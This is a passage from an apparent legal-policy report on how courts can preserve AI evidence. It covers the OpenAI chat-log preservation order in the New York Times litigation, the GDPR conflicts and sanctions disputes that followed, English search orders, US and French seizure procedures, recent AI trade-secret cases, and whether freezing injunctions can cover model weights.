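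In the same year, the US Court of Federal Claims used a shorter test in *Pueblo of Laguna v. United States*, requiring that the order be necessary and not unduly burdensome. OpenAI relied on a 2010 decision from New York involving the oil company Chevron, in which the judge wrote that courts should ordinarily have "some substantial basis for believing that it would serve a useful purpose" before ordering preservation.

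Wang's May 2025 orders cite none of these decisions, but her reasoning fits the three factors fairly well. The risk of loss was clear, because OpenAI openly deleted chats every day. The parties disagreed about how much losing the chats would harm the News Plaintiffs and how hard it would be for OpenAI to prevent that loss.

The same test would apply differently to a model's weights. A court would often not know whether the developer meant to delete them. But the loss could be irreparable and keeping a copy would cost the developer little, so even a modest risk of deletion might justify an order.

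### OpenAI's objections and the court's answers

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider on 15 May, and she refused the next day. OpenAI filed a longer brief on 23 May, then took its objections to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, on 3 June. Stein could overturn Wang's order only if it was clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

**Nobody had shown that the deleted chats mattered.** OpenAI already had tens of billions of chats, far more than anyone could read, and the parties expected to study a sample. Deleted chats would help only if they differed from the rest. The News Plaintiffs argued that they did, because people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall would want to hide it. OpenAI called this speculation and noted that, by the News Plaintiffs' own estimate, only 0.006% of the data might be relevant.

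Wang (2025), in a second *Order* dated 16 May, answered with a hypothetical from the January hearing in which a user finds a way around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. OpenAI had not explained why that would not happen. Stein upheld the order at a hearing on 26 June. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025).

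The inference is plausible but weakly supported. The News Plaintiffs had not produced any real examples, though that would have been hard to do while OpenAI held the chats and was deleting them. The 0.006% figure can also still mean many chats, since 0.006% of ten billion is 600,000.

One way to settle the question was to compare deleted chats with retained ones. In its brief of 23 May, OpenAI (2025) offered two random, anonymised samples. One would contain only chats that it ordinarily kept, and the other would also include chats that it would ordinarily have deleted. The News Plaintiffs rejected the offer, but Wang endorsed it at a hearing on 27 May, according to OpenAI.

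Mixing deleted chats with retained ones would have made any difference between them harder to see. Suppose users delete a tenth of their chats, and relevant material is twice as common in those. If 0.006% of retained chats are relevant, a million retained chats would include about 60 relevant ones and a million mixed chats about 66, a gap that chance could easily produce. A million deleted chats would include about 120.

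OpenAI eventually ran a comparison under a court order. The public version of the News Plaintiffs' later filing leaves out the result, so outsiders still do not know whether the deleted chats were different.

OpenAI objected that full compliance would take too much engineering, estimating that it would need months of engineers' time and a sum redacted in the public filing. But it also told Wang that it was "taking the steps it can to comply", which she took as the answer to her question about whether it could. After the hearing on 27 May, she limited the order to what OpenAI had already preserved, which was the text of conversations from the consumer versions of ChatGPT and from the API.

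**OpenAI argued that the order betrayed users' trust.** People discuss their finances, marriages and business plans with ChatGPT, and OpenAI had promised that they could delete those chats. OpenAI compared the order to stopping every Gmail user from deleting emails because a few might have copied a newspaper article. Wang recognised the concern but treated it as one part of an open question about proportionality. Her order to keep the deleted chats separate from the rest partly addressed it.

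She also rejected, on procedural grounds, an outsider's motion to join the case and object. That left OpenAI to speak for its users, although it had its own reasons for wanting fewer logs in evidence.

**The theory that users might delete chats to cover their tracks did not fit the API**, because API customers cannot ask OpenAI to delete particular logs. Wang kept the API logs under the order anyway. OpenAI was right that the paywall hypothetical doesn't explain this, but there is a better justification. OpenAI deleted every customer's API logs after 30 days, so it had no large stock of older ones to sample, and its argument that it already kept billions of similar chats did not work for the API.

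### The October agreement

The preservation order ended by agreement. On 9 October 2025 Wang's court issued the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats as of 26 September, 136 days after the original order began. OpenAI had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

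OpenAI also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the News Plaintiffs had listed, wherever the users were. Judging by their names, most of the domains belong to news sites. The agreement did not change OpenAI's separate duty under Rule 37(e).

This was close to OpenAI's offer in May to preserve the chats of any account that the News Plaintiffs could connect to relevant output. They had rejected that too. The 136 days of blanket preservation gave them a stock of deleted chats. This at least served the purpose described in MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), which was to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence.

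### Deletion rights in Europe

European users got an exception presumably because their law gives them a much firmer right to deletion. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can make a company erase their personal data in several situations, such as when they withdraw the consent the company relied on. The company normally has a month to respond. If it ignores the right, a regulator can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The United Kingdom kept very similar rules after leaving the EU.

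Between May and September 2025, a user in Paris could demand that OpenAI delete a chat that a judge in New York had ordered it to keep. The GDPR has two exceptions that might seem to help. One lets a company refuse to erase data that it has a legal obligation to keep, but the obligation must come from EU or member state law, so an American court order does not count.

A company can also keep data that is necessary "for the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims". The text does not limit this to European courts, and OpenAI could have argued that it was defending itself against the Times. But it would have had to show that the data was necessary for that defence. This is easy to show for one user's chats when a court asks about that user, but much harder for every deleted chat in Europe when even OpenAI's opponents thought that very few were relevant.

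In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that American courts can order a party to produce evidence even when a foreign law forbids disclosing it. The judge is supposed to weigh the foreign country's interests first. Wang did not weigh them in her two written orders. She mentioned "numerous privacy laws and regulations" only to say that OpenAI must preserve the chats regardless.

OpenAI had given her little legal argument to consider. Its briefs of 23 May and 3 June list no privacy statutes among their authorities and rely on American court decisions about privacy in general. So nobody properly argued the conflict with the GDPR, and the parties resolved it in one clause of an agreement. By then OpenAI had been holding some European users' deleted chats for more than four months.

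The conflict is milder inside the United States. California's privacy law, for example, lets a company keep data when it needs to comply with a court order.

### Twenty million logs, then 88 million more

Preserving logs does not give the other side a right to read them. The News Plaintiffs first asked for a sample of 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost, and the two sides settled on 20 million. If 0.006% of chats were relevant, as estimated, a sample that size would contain about 1,200 of them.

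OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample and wanted to produce only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) reports. He reasoned that users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose phones the government taps, because they had voluntarily disclosed their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. This reasoning applies less easily to deleted chats, which OpenAI would not have kept in the normal course of business.

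OpenAI produced the first version in December 2025, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, over a thousand per chat. Wang called the data "unusable" at a hearing in January, and OpenAI supplied a more readable version a week later.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million chats, again with users' identities protected. These chats date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They are therefore better evidence of what the unfiltered models did. Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, quotes Wang's finding in the same ruling that OpenAI's designated witness, Vincent Monaco, "was not sufficiently or properly prepared"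 to be questioned under oath. She later ordered him to testify again.

### The accusations of deletion and concealment

The News Plaintiffs had already asked for sanctions in January. *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL* (Lidgett, 2026) describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had properly maintained its output logs. According to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, the plaintiffs wanted OpenAI to explain the full scope of what it had destroyed and say whether it could recover any of it. At a hearing on 11 February, Wang said there was "an ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied with her order of May 2025, "given how explicit it was". In March she put off a decision on sanctions.

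Monaco testified again on 8 April, and in July the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a much longer motion based partly on what he said. It makes four main accusations:

- On at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, OpenAI compressed tens of billions of chats in a way that made them unsearchable.
- It deleted virtually all its API logs and billions of consumer chats.
- It went on deleting after Wang's order. More than a million of the chats chosen for the 20 million sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and OpenAI put other chats in their place. It replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error".
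- It told the court that it had no tool for searching its logs for the newspapers' articles, when it had already built such tools for an internal project called Giraffe.

The last accusation may be the most damaging. Wang and the News Plaintiffs had spent more than eight months on a sampling process because they believed OpenAI could not simply search its logs. Monaco had told the court that a search system would be costly to build, and that removing personal details from a sample of 20 million chats would take weeks of extra work. But according to the motion, OpenAI had already assembled the collection of 78 million chats and removed such details from it by June 2023. OpenAI says the collection was not representative and had been available for the plaintiffs to inspect since April 2025.

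Whether OpenAI disobeyed the preservation order is harder to judge. The News Plaintiffs write that it "took no steps" to comply, but the testimony they cite is blacked out. In June 2025 OpenAI told Stein that it was preserving new chats from ChatGPT and the API. The October 2025 agreement, which the News Plaintiffs signed, refers to the "segregated data tables that OpenAI created in response to the Preservation Order". OpenAI must therefore have taken some steps, even if it failed to preserve the chats in the sample.

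A deletion in August 2025 would have breached the order, whereas one in October might have breached only the general duty to preserve evidence. The public version of the motion does not show when each chat disappeared. It also says that OpenAI deleted or replaced 10% of the sample, although the motion's own figures add up to nearer 9%. OpenAI still has the compressed chats, but they are expensive to search.

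The News Plaintiffs want Wang to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to accept as established that ChatGPT reproduced their articles on a large scale. They also want her to tell the jury this and to make OpenAI pay some of their costs.

The preservation order gives the plaintiffs an extra route to these sanctions. Under Rule 37(e), the harshest sanctions require proof that OpenAI meant to deprive them of the evidence. The plaintiffs also rely on Rule 37(b), which applies when a party disobeys a court's orders about evidence and doesn't require such proof in its text. Judges consider whether the disobedience was wilful, how long it lasted, whether the party had been warned, and whether a milder sanction would work. An explicit order can therefore make sanctions easier to obtain, even against a company that already had a duty to keep the evidence.

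OpenAI denies the accusations, which its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called "blatantly false allegations" and part of an effort to invade the privacy of people who have nothing to do with the case (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, 2026). In its formal response in August, OpenAI argued that the News Plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case. It said it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also argued that the motion misrepresents routine practices in heavily contested lawsuits (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

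As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on the July motion. OpenAI's chronology, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, lists no decision on it, though OpenAI would have little reason to publicize a loss. The main question in the case, whether copyright law allowed OpenAI to train on the articles, was also undecided as of 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

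### Lessons for later orders

Wang went from preserving none of the deleted chats to preserving all of them. She could have told OpenAI to keep a random 1%. That would probably have been enough to test whether deleted chats contained more newspaper text than other chats, and 99% of deletions would have gone ahead as users expected. But OpenAI would also have deleted 99% of any infringing chats.

A sample of the logs would be no use if the suspected breach were a single act, such as the break-in at the Medicare portal, because most of the evidence may be in the log of one run, which a sample could miss. But an investigator who knows about the act can usually name the system and the dates, so the order can be limited to those logs. Logs from a developer's own tests should also contain far less of its users' personal data, so keeping them would mostly avoid the conflict with deletion rights.

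The most successful part of the order was the requirement to segregate the deleted chats. Because they were in separate tables, the parties could later agree to release the European ones from preservation and keep the rest. An order that only told OpenAI to stop deleting would have left the deleted chats mixed with everything else.

The lack of an end date was a mistake. OpenAI had to keep asking for release, and the News Plaintiffs had little reason to hurry with the comparison that might have shown the order was unnecessary. But an order with a fixed end date can expire too early, and the European Commission's order to X may run out before the Grok investigation is finished. Wang could have set the order to expire after 60 days unless the News Plaintiffs used the comparison to show that deleted chats were different.

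The order's most serious gap was that it gave nobody a way to check whether OpenAI was obeying it. Wang did not require a sworn list of the deletion processes OpenAI had stopped or regular counts of the chats it had set aside, and she did not appoint a neutral expert to examine the tables. Nine months later she was still asking whether OpenAI had complied. The News Plaintiffs had to question an OpenAI employee under oath twice to learn what they did.

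By one count, the dispute over this evidence took at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings. The Times has spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies. Few victims of an AI incident could afford to check a developer's compliance through litigation like this, and some regulators couldn't either.

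## Can a court seize AI evidence by surprise?

OpenAI knew for sixteen months before Wang's preservation order that the Times wanted ChatGPT's logs. Early warning does little harm if a company deletes data on a fixed schedule and says so, but it is dangerous if the company would deliberately destroy evidence as soon as it heard of a claim. English judges developed the search order in the 1970s for defendants like that. A judge could make one against an AI developer today, but it would work much better on phones and laptops than on a frontier model.

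### The Anton Piller case

Anton Piller was a German manufacturer of electric motors and generators. In October 1975, two managers at its English agent, Manufacturing Processes, told the company that their employer was secretly sending Anton Piller's drawings to German competitors who wanted to copy its machines. A telex from one of the competitors supported their story. Anton Piller was about to launch a new product and feared that the agent would burn the papers or send them abroad if it learned of a lawsuit.

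The first judge banned the agent from using the drawings but refused to make an order letting Anton Piller look for them. He thought such an order could become an "instrument of oppression" when a rich company accused a small one. Anton Piller appealed, and within a week the appeal judges had heard its lawyer in private, without telling the agent, and made the order.

In the Court of Appeal's *Anton Piller KG v Manufacturing Processes Ltd & Ors* (1975), Lord Justice Ormrod set three conditions for an order of this kind:

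- the applicant must have an extremely strong case on the evidence so far;
- the actual or potential damage to the applicant must be very serious;
- there must be clear evidence that the other side has incriminating documents or things, and a real possibility that it will destroy them before a normal hearing can take place.

Lord Denning, the senior judge, added that the inspection should do "no real harm to the defendant or his case".

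Denning also insisted that the order was not a search warrant. English courts cannot authorise anyone to force their way into a building to look for evidence in a private dispute, so the court orders the defendant to let the visitors in. If he refuses, they must leave and tell the judge, who can fine or imprison him for contempt of court and may also conclude that he had something to hide.

The order therefore works only if somebody on the premises is willing and able to obey it.

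Even the original order did not secure all the evidence immediately. Anton Piller's barrister told the judges that the agent had let the visitors in, but that one of the agent's directors was abroad with one of the most important files. The barrister was not satisfied that the file had come back intact.

### The abuses and the safeguards

Claimants soon began to abuse search orders. In *Columbia Picture Industries v Robinson* (1987), film companies combined one with a freezing injunction to close down a video pirate who also had a lawful business. Their solicitors took material that the order did not cover and lost some of it. The judge found that they had also withheld relevant facts when applying for the order, and awarded the pirate £10,000.

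In *Lock International v Beswick* (1989), a maker of metal detectors obtained an order to search a competitor's offices and the homes of three former employees, and to take the competitor's prototypes and computer records. Mr Justice Hoffmann cancelled it. He reasoned that a person who takes a customer list will not necessarily defy a court order to keep documents, so a judge should consider a simple preservation order first. The same reasoning would protect many AI developers, because strong evidence that a company crossed a red line isn't by itself evidence that it would destroy files after a judge told it to keep them.

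A third case, *Universal Thermosensors v Hibben* (1992), led to the main safeguard. The claimant's managing director had used an order to go through all of a competitor's documents. The judge recommended that an experienced solicitor from outside the claimant's firm serve each order, supervise the search and report to the court. The senior judges adopted this recommendation in 1994, and Parliament gave search orders a basis in statute in 1997.

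By then most evidence was moving onto computers, which an expert can copy completely without disturbing the data, making what lawyers call a forensic image. In *TBD v Simons* (2020), the Court of Appeal explained why an image needs its own safeguards. The company TBD had sued a former employee, Andrew Simons, and his new firm, and obtained an order under which an expert copied their devices. TBD's solicitors then had the expert search the copies with keywords they had chosen, although Simons had objected and no judge had approved the list. More than 100,000 documents matched. The solicitors used some of them to threaten other people with legal action and to question one of the new firm's customers.

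Lord Justice Arnold held that the order was meant only to preserve evidence. Making an image does that, so reading the image is a separate step that needs its own justification. He said that the expert should normally keep the image unopened until both sides have had a hearing, and that the claimant may not choose the search method alone. A judge willing to order imaging should also presume that a traditional search is unnecessary.

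Developers' strongest objection to a search of AI evidence is that outsiders would see their trade secrets. Copying the evidence without opening it avoids most of that harm.

### The current English procedure

The Civil Procedure Rule Committee's *The Civil Procedure (Amendment) Rules 2025* (2025), in force since 6 April 2025, lists the imaging order as a separate remedy and requires applicants to start from a standard text that covers both searching and imaging. The Ministry of Justice's *Model for a Search and Imaging Order* (2025) sets out that text. An order based on it would work roughly as follows.

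The applicant swears a statement explaining why the evidence would probably disappear without the order. Because the other side is absent, the applicant must give the judge "full and frank disclosure", including facts that hurt its own case. A judge who later finds that the applicant held something back can cancel the order.

The supervising solicitor normally delivers the order on a weekday morning and explains it in everyday language. The respondent can ask for up to two hours to get legal advice. During that time, the supervising solicitor and up to two others may wait inside but may not start searching. The respondent must not tell anyone except its lawyers about the order until the next hearing, usually one or two weeks later.

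The respondent must also give an independent IT expert access to its devices and online accounts, with all the passwords, keys and security tokens needed to open them. The expert makes two complete copies and holds them for the court. The applicant may not look at the copies without the court's permission. The respondent may not use the devices or accounts until the copying is finished.

The applicant promises to pay for any loss the order causes to the respondent or to outsiders, if the court later decides that the applicant should pay. The judge may require a bank guarantee to back this promise.

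The 1997 statute allows searches only of premises in England and Wales. The standard text has no such limit for online accounts and covers any under the respondent's control. But the New Law Journal lists cloud-based data among the problems the new text leaves unresolved.

### American and French versions

The United States has a narrower and more forceful procedure. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal judge can order property seized ex parte (without hearing the other side), but only in "extraordinary circumstances" and to stop a trade secret from spreading. The applicant must show, among other things, that the target would evade an ordinary injunction and would destroy or hide the material if warned. Federal officers carry out the seizure, and the judge can let them use force to open locked areas. The court keeps what they take, stores it away from any network unless both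 sides agree otherwise, and must hold a hearing within seven days. Only the owner of a trade secret can apply, so the procedure would suit a developer whose weights had been stolen but not the victim of a dangerous model.

Even owners of trade secrets often ask for something milder than a surprise seizure. In November 2025 the start-up Juries.AI sued a co-founder, alleging that he had kept control of its source code and cloud accounts after it dismissed him. A judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a restraining order before hearing from him (*Order Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause*). The company's lawyer had already emailed him the papers, so the order should not have come as a surprise.

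Surprise seizures are much easier to obtain in France. In a *saisie-contrefaçon* (infringement seizure), the owner of a patent, copyright or other intellectual property right asks a judge, without notifying the other side, to send in a bailiff, often with a technical expert. The bailiff can describe the suspected copies in detail, take samples, or remove the copies and related documents. Unlike in England, the owner does not have to show that the other side would destroy evidence. But the owner must sue within 20 working days or 31 calendar days, whichever is longer, or the seizure becomes void. A copyright owner could use the procedure to look for evidence of what a developer trained on. If a red line does not concern intellectual property, Article 145 of the French Code of Civil Procedure is the better option. It lets a judge order steps to preserve evidence before a lawsuit if the applicant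 has a legitimate reason, and to do so without notice if the circumstances require surprise.

### *xAI v. Li*

Two recent cases in California show what American judges will order when an AI company's secrets are at stake. Neither involved a surprise raid.

xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former employee, over confidential files that it said he had copied before a planned move to OpenAI. On 2 September 2025, after a hearing with both sides, Judge Rita Lin made a sweeping order against him. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Li had three business days to surrender control of his personal devices and online storage, including email and cloud accounts, along with the passwords. A forensic examination would follow, lasting no more than 14 days, to find xAI's information and "remediate, and/or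 delete" it. Lin also forbade Li to destroy any relevant data himself, and barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its information was gone.

This is about as close as a court has come to taking AI secrets from someone before trial. But the order targeted one person with a few devices, and Lin limited it to those he had created or used since joining xAI. The three days' grace would also have given Li time to wipe everything. Lin was relying on her ban on deletion and on Li's fear of the consequences of breaking it.

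The order's purpose was also nearly the opposite of preservation, because xAI wanted its information back and Li's copies deleted. The order does not expressly require the examiner to keep a sealed copy of the deleted files, although they would be evidence of what Li took. A judge who used the order as a template for a suspected red-line breach would first have to add that requirement.

Lin gave Li until the next day to say which parts of the order he would refuse under his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself. She thought the ban on destroying data did not appear to raise the issue. American companies have no such right, so an AI company could not use it to withhold weights, but an engineer might use it to withhold a personal phone or its passcode.

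### *Apple v. OpenAI*

Apple sued OpenAI, two of its employees and its hardware subsidiary on 10 July 2026, alleging that former Apple staff had taken secrets to help OpenAI build consumer devices. OpenAI denies that it sought Apple's secrets. In August, Apple asked the judge to order OpenAI to preserve all evidence and let Apple inspect its devices and accounts, according to 9to5Mac. At the end of that month, Apple accused OpenAI of actively destroying evidence, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here*.

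On 13 October, Judge Edward Davila partly granted Apple's request for early access to evidence in its trade secrets suit against OpenAI, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). Apple had argued that logs and metadata (data about when and how somebody used a file) might be lost. Davila called this concern "well-taken" and noted that other courts had treated a risk of destruction as a good reason for early access. He gave the defendants 14 days to answer a limited set of requests and five days to hand over what they had already collected, including forensic images of devices. He refused to give Apple early access to all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries, and declined to decide whether anybody had destroyed evidence.

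The disagreement between the two sides' experts shows how easily this kind of evidence can be lost. Apple's expert concluded that Chang Liu, one of the employees, had told a colleague in June to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to use them more. Resetting a device can wipe its records, and ordinary use can gradually overwrite the traces that remain. The defendants replied that Apple was not claiming either of them had deleted or restored anything.

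The day after the ruling, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices, as Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. By then, Davila had said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). Apple got much of what a search order would have given it, but 95 days had passed between the lawsuit and the ruling, which would have given anyone at OpenAI who wanted to wipe a laptop plenty of time to do so.

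### Trying it on a frontier developer

Suppose an English judge makes a search and imaging order against a frontier developer with a London office, covering one model's weights, checkpoints and training logs. The supervising solicitor arrives at the office at 9.30 on a Tuesday.

The weights are probably stored away from the searched premises. Large developers spread their data over many data centres, often in several countries, and rent some of them from cloud companies. Nearly all the important files may therefore be abroad, whereas the missing file in the Anton Piller case was in a director's luggage. An English search order doesn't let the search party enter a building in Texas. The party can demand access to the developer's cloud accounts, but somebody in London has to be able to log in. A developer that takes theft seriously encrypts its weights, gives very few employees access, and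 may require a second person to approve any copy. An employee who really lacks access cannot be blamed for failing to provide it.

If somebody does log in, the expert has to know what to copy. The model's public name may not appear in the storage system, which could hold thousands of checkpoints under internal code names. Only the developer's engineers can identify the right one. The standard order requires the respondent to disclose where the listed items are, but engineers need time to find them, and a hostile engineer could easily point to the wrong version.

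Copying takes time too. Over a fast connection of ten gigabits per second, a terabyte takes about 13 minutes and a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) more than nine days. One set of weights is a few terabytes, which is manageable. But the standard order covers the entire contents of every device and account that may contain relevant material, which for a frontier developer could mean many petabytes. The developer could not use those devices or accounts until the expert had finished, so the order might take its products offline for weeks. No sensible judge would allow that, so the order would have to name particular files, and the applicant may not know enough to name them.

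All of this removes the element of surprise, because lawyers, security staff and engineers on two continents will have heard about the order before the expert has copied any large file. From then on, the evidence is safe only if the company obeys the ban on deleting it. An ordinary preservation order would impose the same ban, so the search order gains the applicant a few hours at most.

Cost is another obstacle. A large developer could lose millions of pounds for each day offline, and the applicant would have promised to cover those losses if the court later found the order unjustified. A bereaved family could not credibly make that promise. A regulator might not have to, since English courts do not usually require it from public authorities enforcing the law.

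Most applicants would fail Ormrod's third condition anyway. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an OpenAI email that offered supporting evidence, and a judge would be unlikely to find that a company that had volunteered evidence was about to destroy its files. Anton Piller succeeded because two insiders came forward. An applicant against an AI developer would probably need a whistleblower too, ideally one who had heard someone discuss deleting the evidence.

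A surprise order might work better against the developer's cloud provider than against the developer. A cloud provider can often take a snapshot of a customer's storage without the customer's help. The snapshot would normally still be encrypted, which protects the developer's secrets, and a second order could forbid the developer to destroy the keys. But the English rule on getting documents from people outside the case requires the applicant to notify every other party, including the developer, so the applicant would have to persuade the judge to use the court's general powers instead. This method would not work against a developer that runs its own data centres.

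### What surprise can still catch

A search party has a much better chance of securing records that are small, stored on devices in the building, and easy for one person to delete in a minute. These include messages on employees' phones, private notes, draft test reports and an engineer's local command history, which can show who knew about a breach. An expert can copy a laptop in a few hours, and the 14 devices in the Apple case would take a few days. People may be more willing to delete an embarrassing chat than a company's model, because deleting a model takes several colleagues and leaves traces.

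The developer's own index of its models might be the most useful thing to copy. Developers need some record of which checkpoints exist, when they saved them, where they keep them and when they plan to delete them. Such an index is tiny compared with the weights, so an expert could copy it quickly. The developer would still hold every checkpoint, but if one later went missing, the court would know it had existed and could demand an explanation.

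## Can a model be frozen like a bank account?

The freezing injunction dates from 1975, the same year as the Anton Piller decision, and two of the same judges helped create it. People who talk about freezing a model borrow the word from this remedy. But a freezing injunction is meant to ensure that a defendant who loses can pay, and a model can disappear or spread in ways that money can't.

### The *Mareva* and the money in London

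The owners of the cargo ship *Mareva* hired it out at $3,850 a day for a trip to the Far East, and the hiring company sublet it to carry fertiliser to India. The Indian High Commission paid £174,000 into the hiring company's account at a London bank. The company paid the shipowners two instalments of hire, missed the third, and sent telexes saying it would have to stop trading. The shipowners feared that the remaining money would leave the country before they could win a judgment.

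English judges had long refused to freeze a defendant's money for a creditor who had not yet won. The Court of Appeal first granted such a freeze in May 1975, in a short judgment in *Nippon Yusen Kaisha v Karageorgis*. It gave fuller reasons a month later in *Mareva Compania Naviera SA v International Bulkcarriers SA*, a case brought by the owners of the ship *Mareva*. Lord Denning reasoned that a creditor has a right to payment even before a judgment, and that a court may protect this right if the debtor might dispose of its assets to defeat it. The court barred International Bulkcarriers from touching the money until the trial.

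Foxton (2024), in *The Big Freeze*, traces how the remedy has developed since. He is a judge of London's Commercial Court, where a worldwide freezing injunction is now the usual form. An applicant needs:

- a good arguable case, which in 2024 the Court of Appeal equated with a "serious issue to be tried", the ordinary test for interim injunctions;
- assets that the claimant could use to enforce a judgment;
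- a real risk of dissipation, meaning that without the order the defendant might deal with its assets unjustifiably and leave a judgment unpaid;
- an undertaking in damages, which is a promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be unjustified.

In the 1979 case *Third Chandris Shipping Corporation v Unimarine SA*, Denning added that a bond should back the undertaking where suitable. But a claimant who cannot afford a bond may still get an injunction.

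The claimant does not have to show that it will probably win, so the test is much easier to meet than the "extremely strong" case required for a search order. The injunction protects the claimant's chance of enforcing a later judgment for money, but gives it no ownership of the assets and no security over them. If the company that hired the *Mareva* had gone bankrupt, the ship's owners would have had no priority over other creditors in claiming the frozen £174,000. A defendant can also keep using its assets for ordinary business.

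### The American refusal

US federal courts can't freeze a defendant's assets before judgment to secure an ordinary money claim. The Supreme Court decided this in *Grupo Mexicano de Desarrollo, S. A. v. Alliance Bond Fund, Inc* (1999). Investment funds had bought notes from Grupo Mexicano, a Mexican holding company that ran into financial trouble and missed an interest payment. The funds feared that it would pay its Mexican creditors first, and a district judge stopped it from transferring the assets. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the judge had no power to do so. The majority reasoned that federal courts inherited the powers that the English Court of Chancery had in 1789, and English courts didn't begin to freeze assets before judgment until 1975. The majority said it was up to Congress to create such a remedy.

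The decision leaves some room for other cases because it concerned a claim for money in which, as the US Supreme Court put it, the claimants asserted "no lien or equitable interest" in the assets. A developer suing to recover its own stolen weights would be in a different position, as would a public agency acting under a suitable statute. In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued a Cyprus company called GM Universeapps and several others. The US District Court for the Northern District of California froze assets before the defendants had a chance to respond (*Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order as Modified*, 2026).

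*Grupo Mexicano* also doesn't stop a federal judge from ordering a party to keep evidence, as Wang did with OpenAI's logs. An American court therefore doesn't need a Mareva injunction to preserve a model.

### Three threats to a model

A transfer takes money out of a bank account, but a developer that sends a copy of its weights abroad still has the original at home, where an investigator can test it as before. Evidence is lost only if the developer then deletes the original.

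A later ruling on a model faces three threats, and each needs its own prohibition.

| Threat | How it could defeat a ruling | What an order would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Alteration | The developer retrains the model and saves over the old version, so nobody can test the version under suspicion | Overwriting the named files |
| Deletion | The adjudicator has descriptions of the model but not the model | Deleting the files, the code needed to run them or the keys that decrypt them, whether by hand or automatically |
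| Further copying | The adjudicator bans the model after other people have obtained it | Selling or publishing the weights, or sending them outside named systems |

The developer can still publish the weights online if an order bans only deletion, and no later ruling could get them back. An order that bans only transfers lets the developer wipe them.

The ban on copying needs the most careful drafting. A popular model runs as many copies across data centres, and engineers start more when demand rises. An order banning all copying would disrupt the service and stop the developer from making the copy the court wants preserved. The order should therefore allow copies within the developer's own serving system and restrict copies that leave it.

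A Mareva injunction is poorly suited to preserving a model. It normally allows the defendant to carry on ordinary business, which includes deleting old checkpoints to free up storage. In England, the injunction also usually ends if the defendant pays the disputed sum into court, so a rich developer could pay the money and then delete the model. The applicant would also struggle to show a real risk of dissipation, because a large developer could pay most judgments without selling its weights.

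The injunction also works largely because a bank holds the money. The bank usually has no stake in the dispute, controls the account, and risks punishment if it knowingly helps its customer break the order. When a developer keeps its weights on its own servers, there is no such third party. If the developer rents storage from a cloud provider, the provider could at least refuse to delete the weights.

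A Mareva injunction would suit a failing start-up whose model is its only valuable asset. If the start-up tried to sell the weights cheaply to its founder's next company, a creditor could ask a court to stop the sale. Stopping the sale might also keep the evidence available, although that isn't the injunction's purpose.

The standard freezing order includes a disclosure requirement worth borrowing. Foxton explains that the defendant must swear a statement giving the "value, location and detail" of its assets. A court could later check a sworn list of every stored copy of a model, and Wang's order to OpenAI required nothing like it. But a thief could also use the list to find the copies. Foxton warns that a defendant can't take back such information after disclosing it, so a developer should probably give the list to the court and not to its opponent.

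English judges have a power better suited to preserving a model than a freezing order. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 25* of the Civil Procedure Rules lets them order the "detention, custody or preservation of relevant property". They can also allow someone to inspect, sample or experiment on the property. The applicant does not have to own it, as long as the case raises a question about it. An order for experiments might let independent experts test a model before trial.

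### Are weights property?

That power covers "relevant property", and it is unclear whether weights are property. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property, and a weights file is neither. Things in possession are physical objects, such as a bag of gold, and things in action are rights that exist only because a court will enforce them, such as debts.

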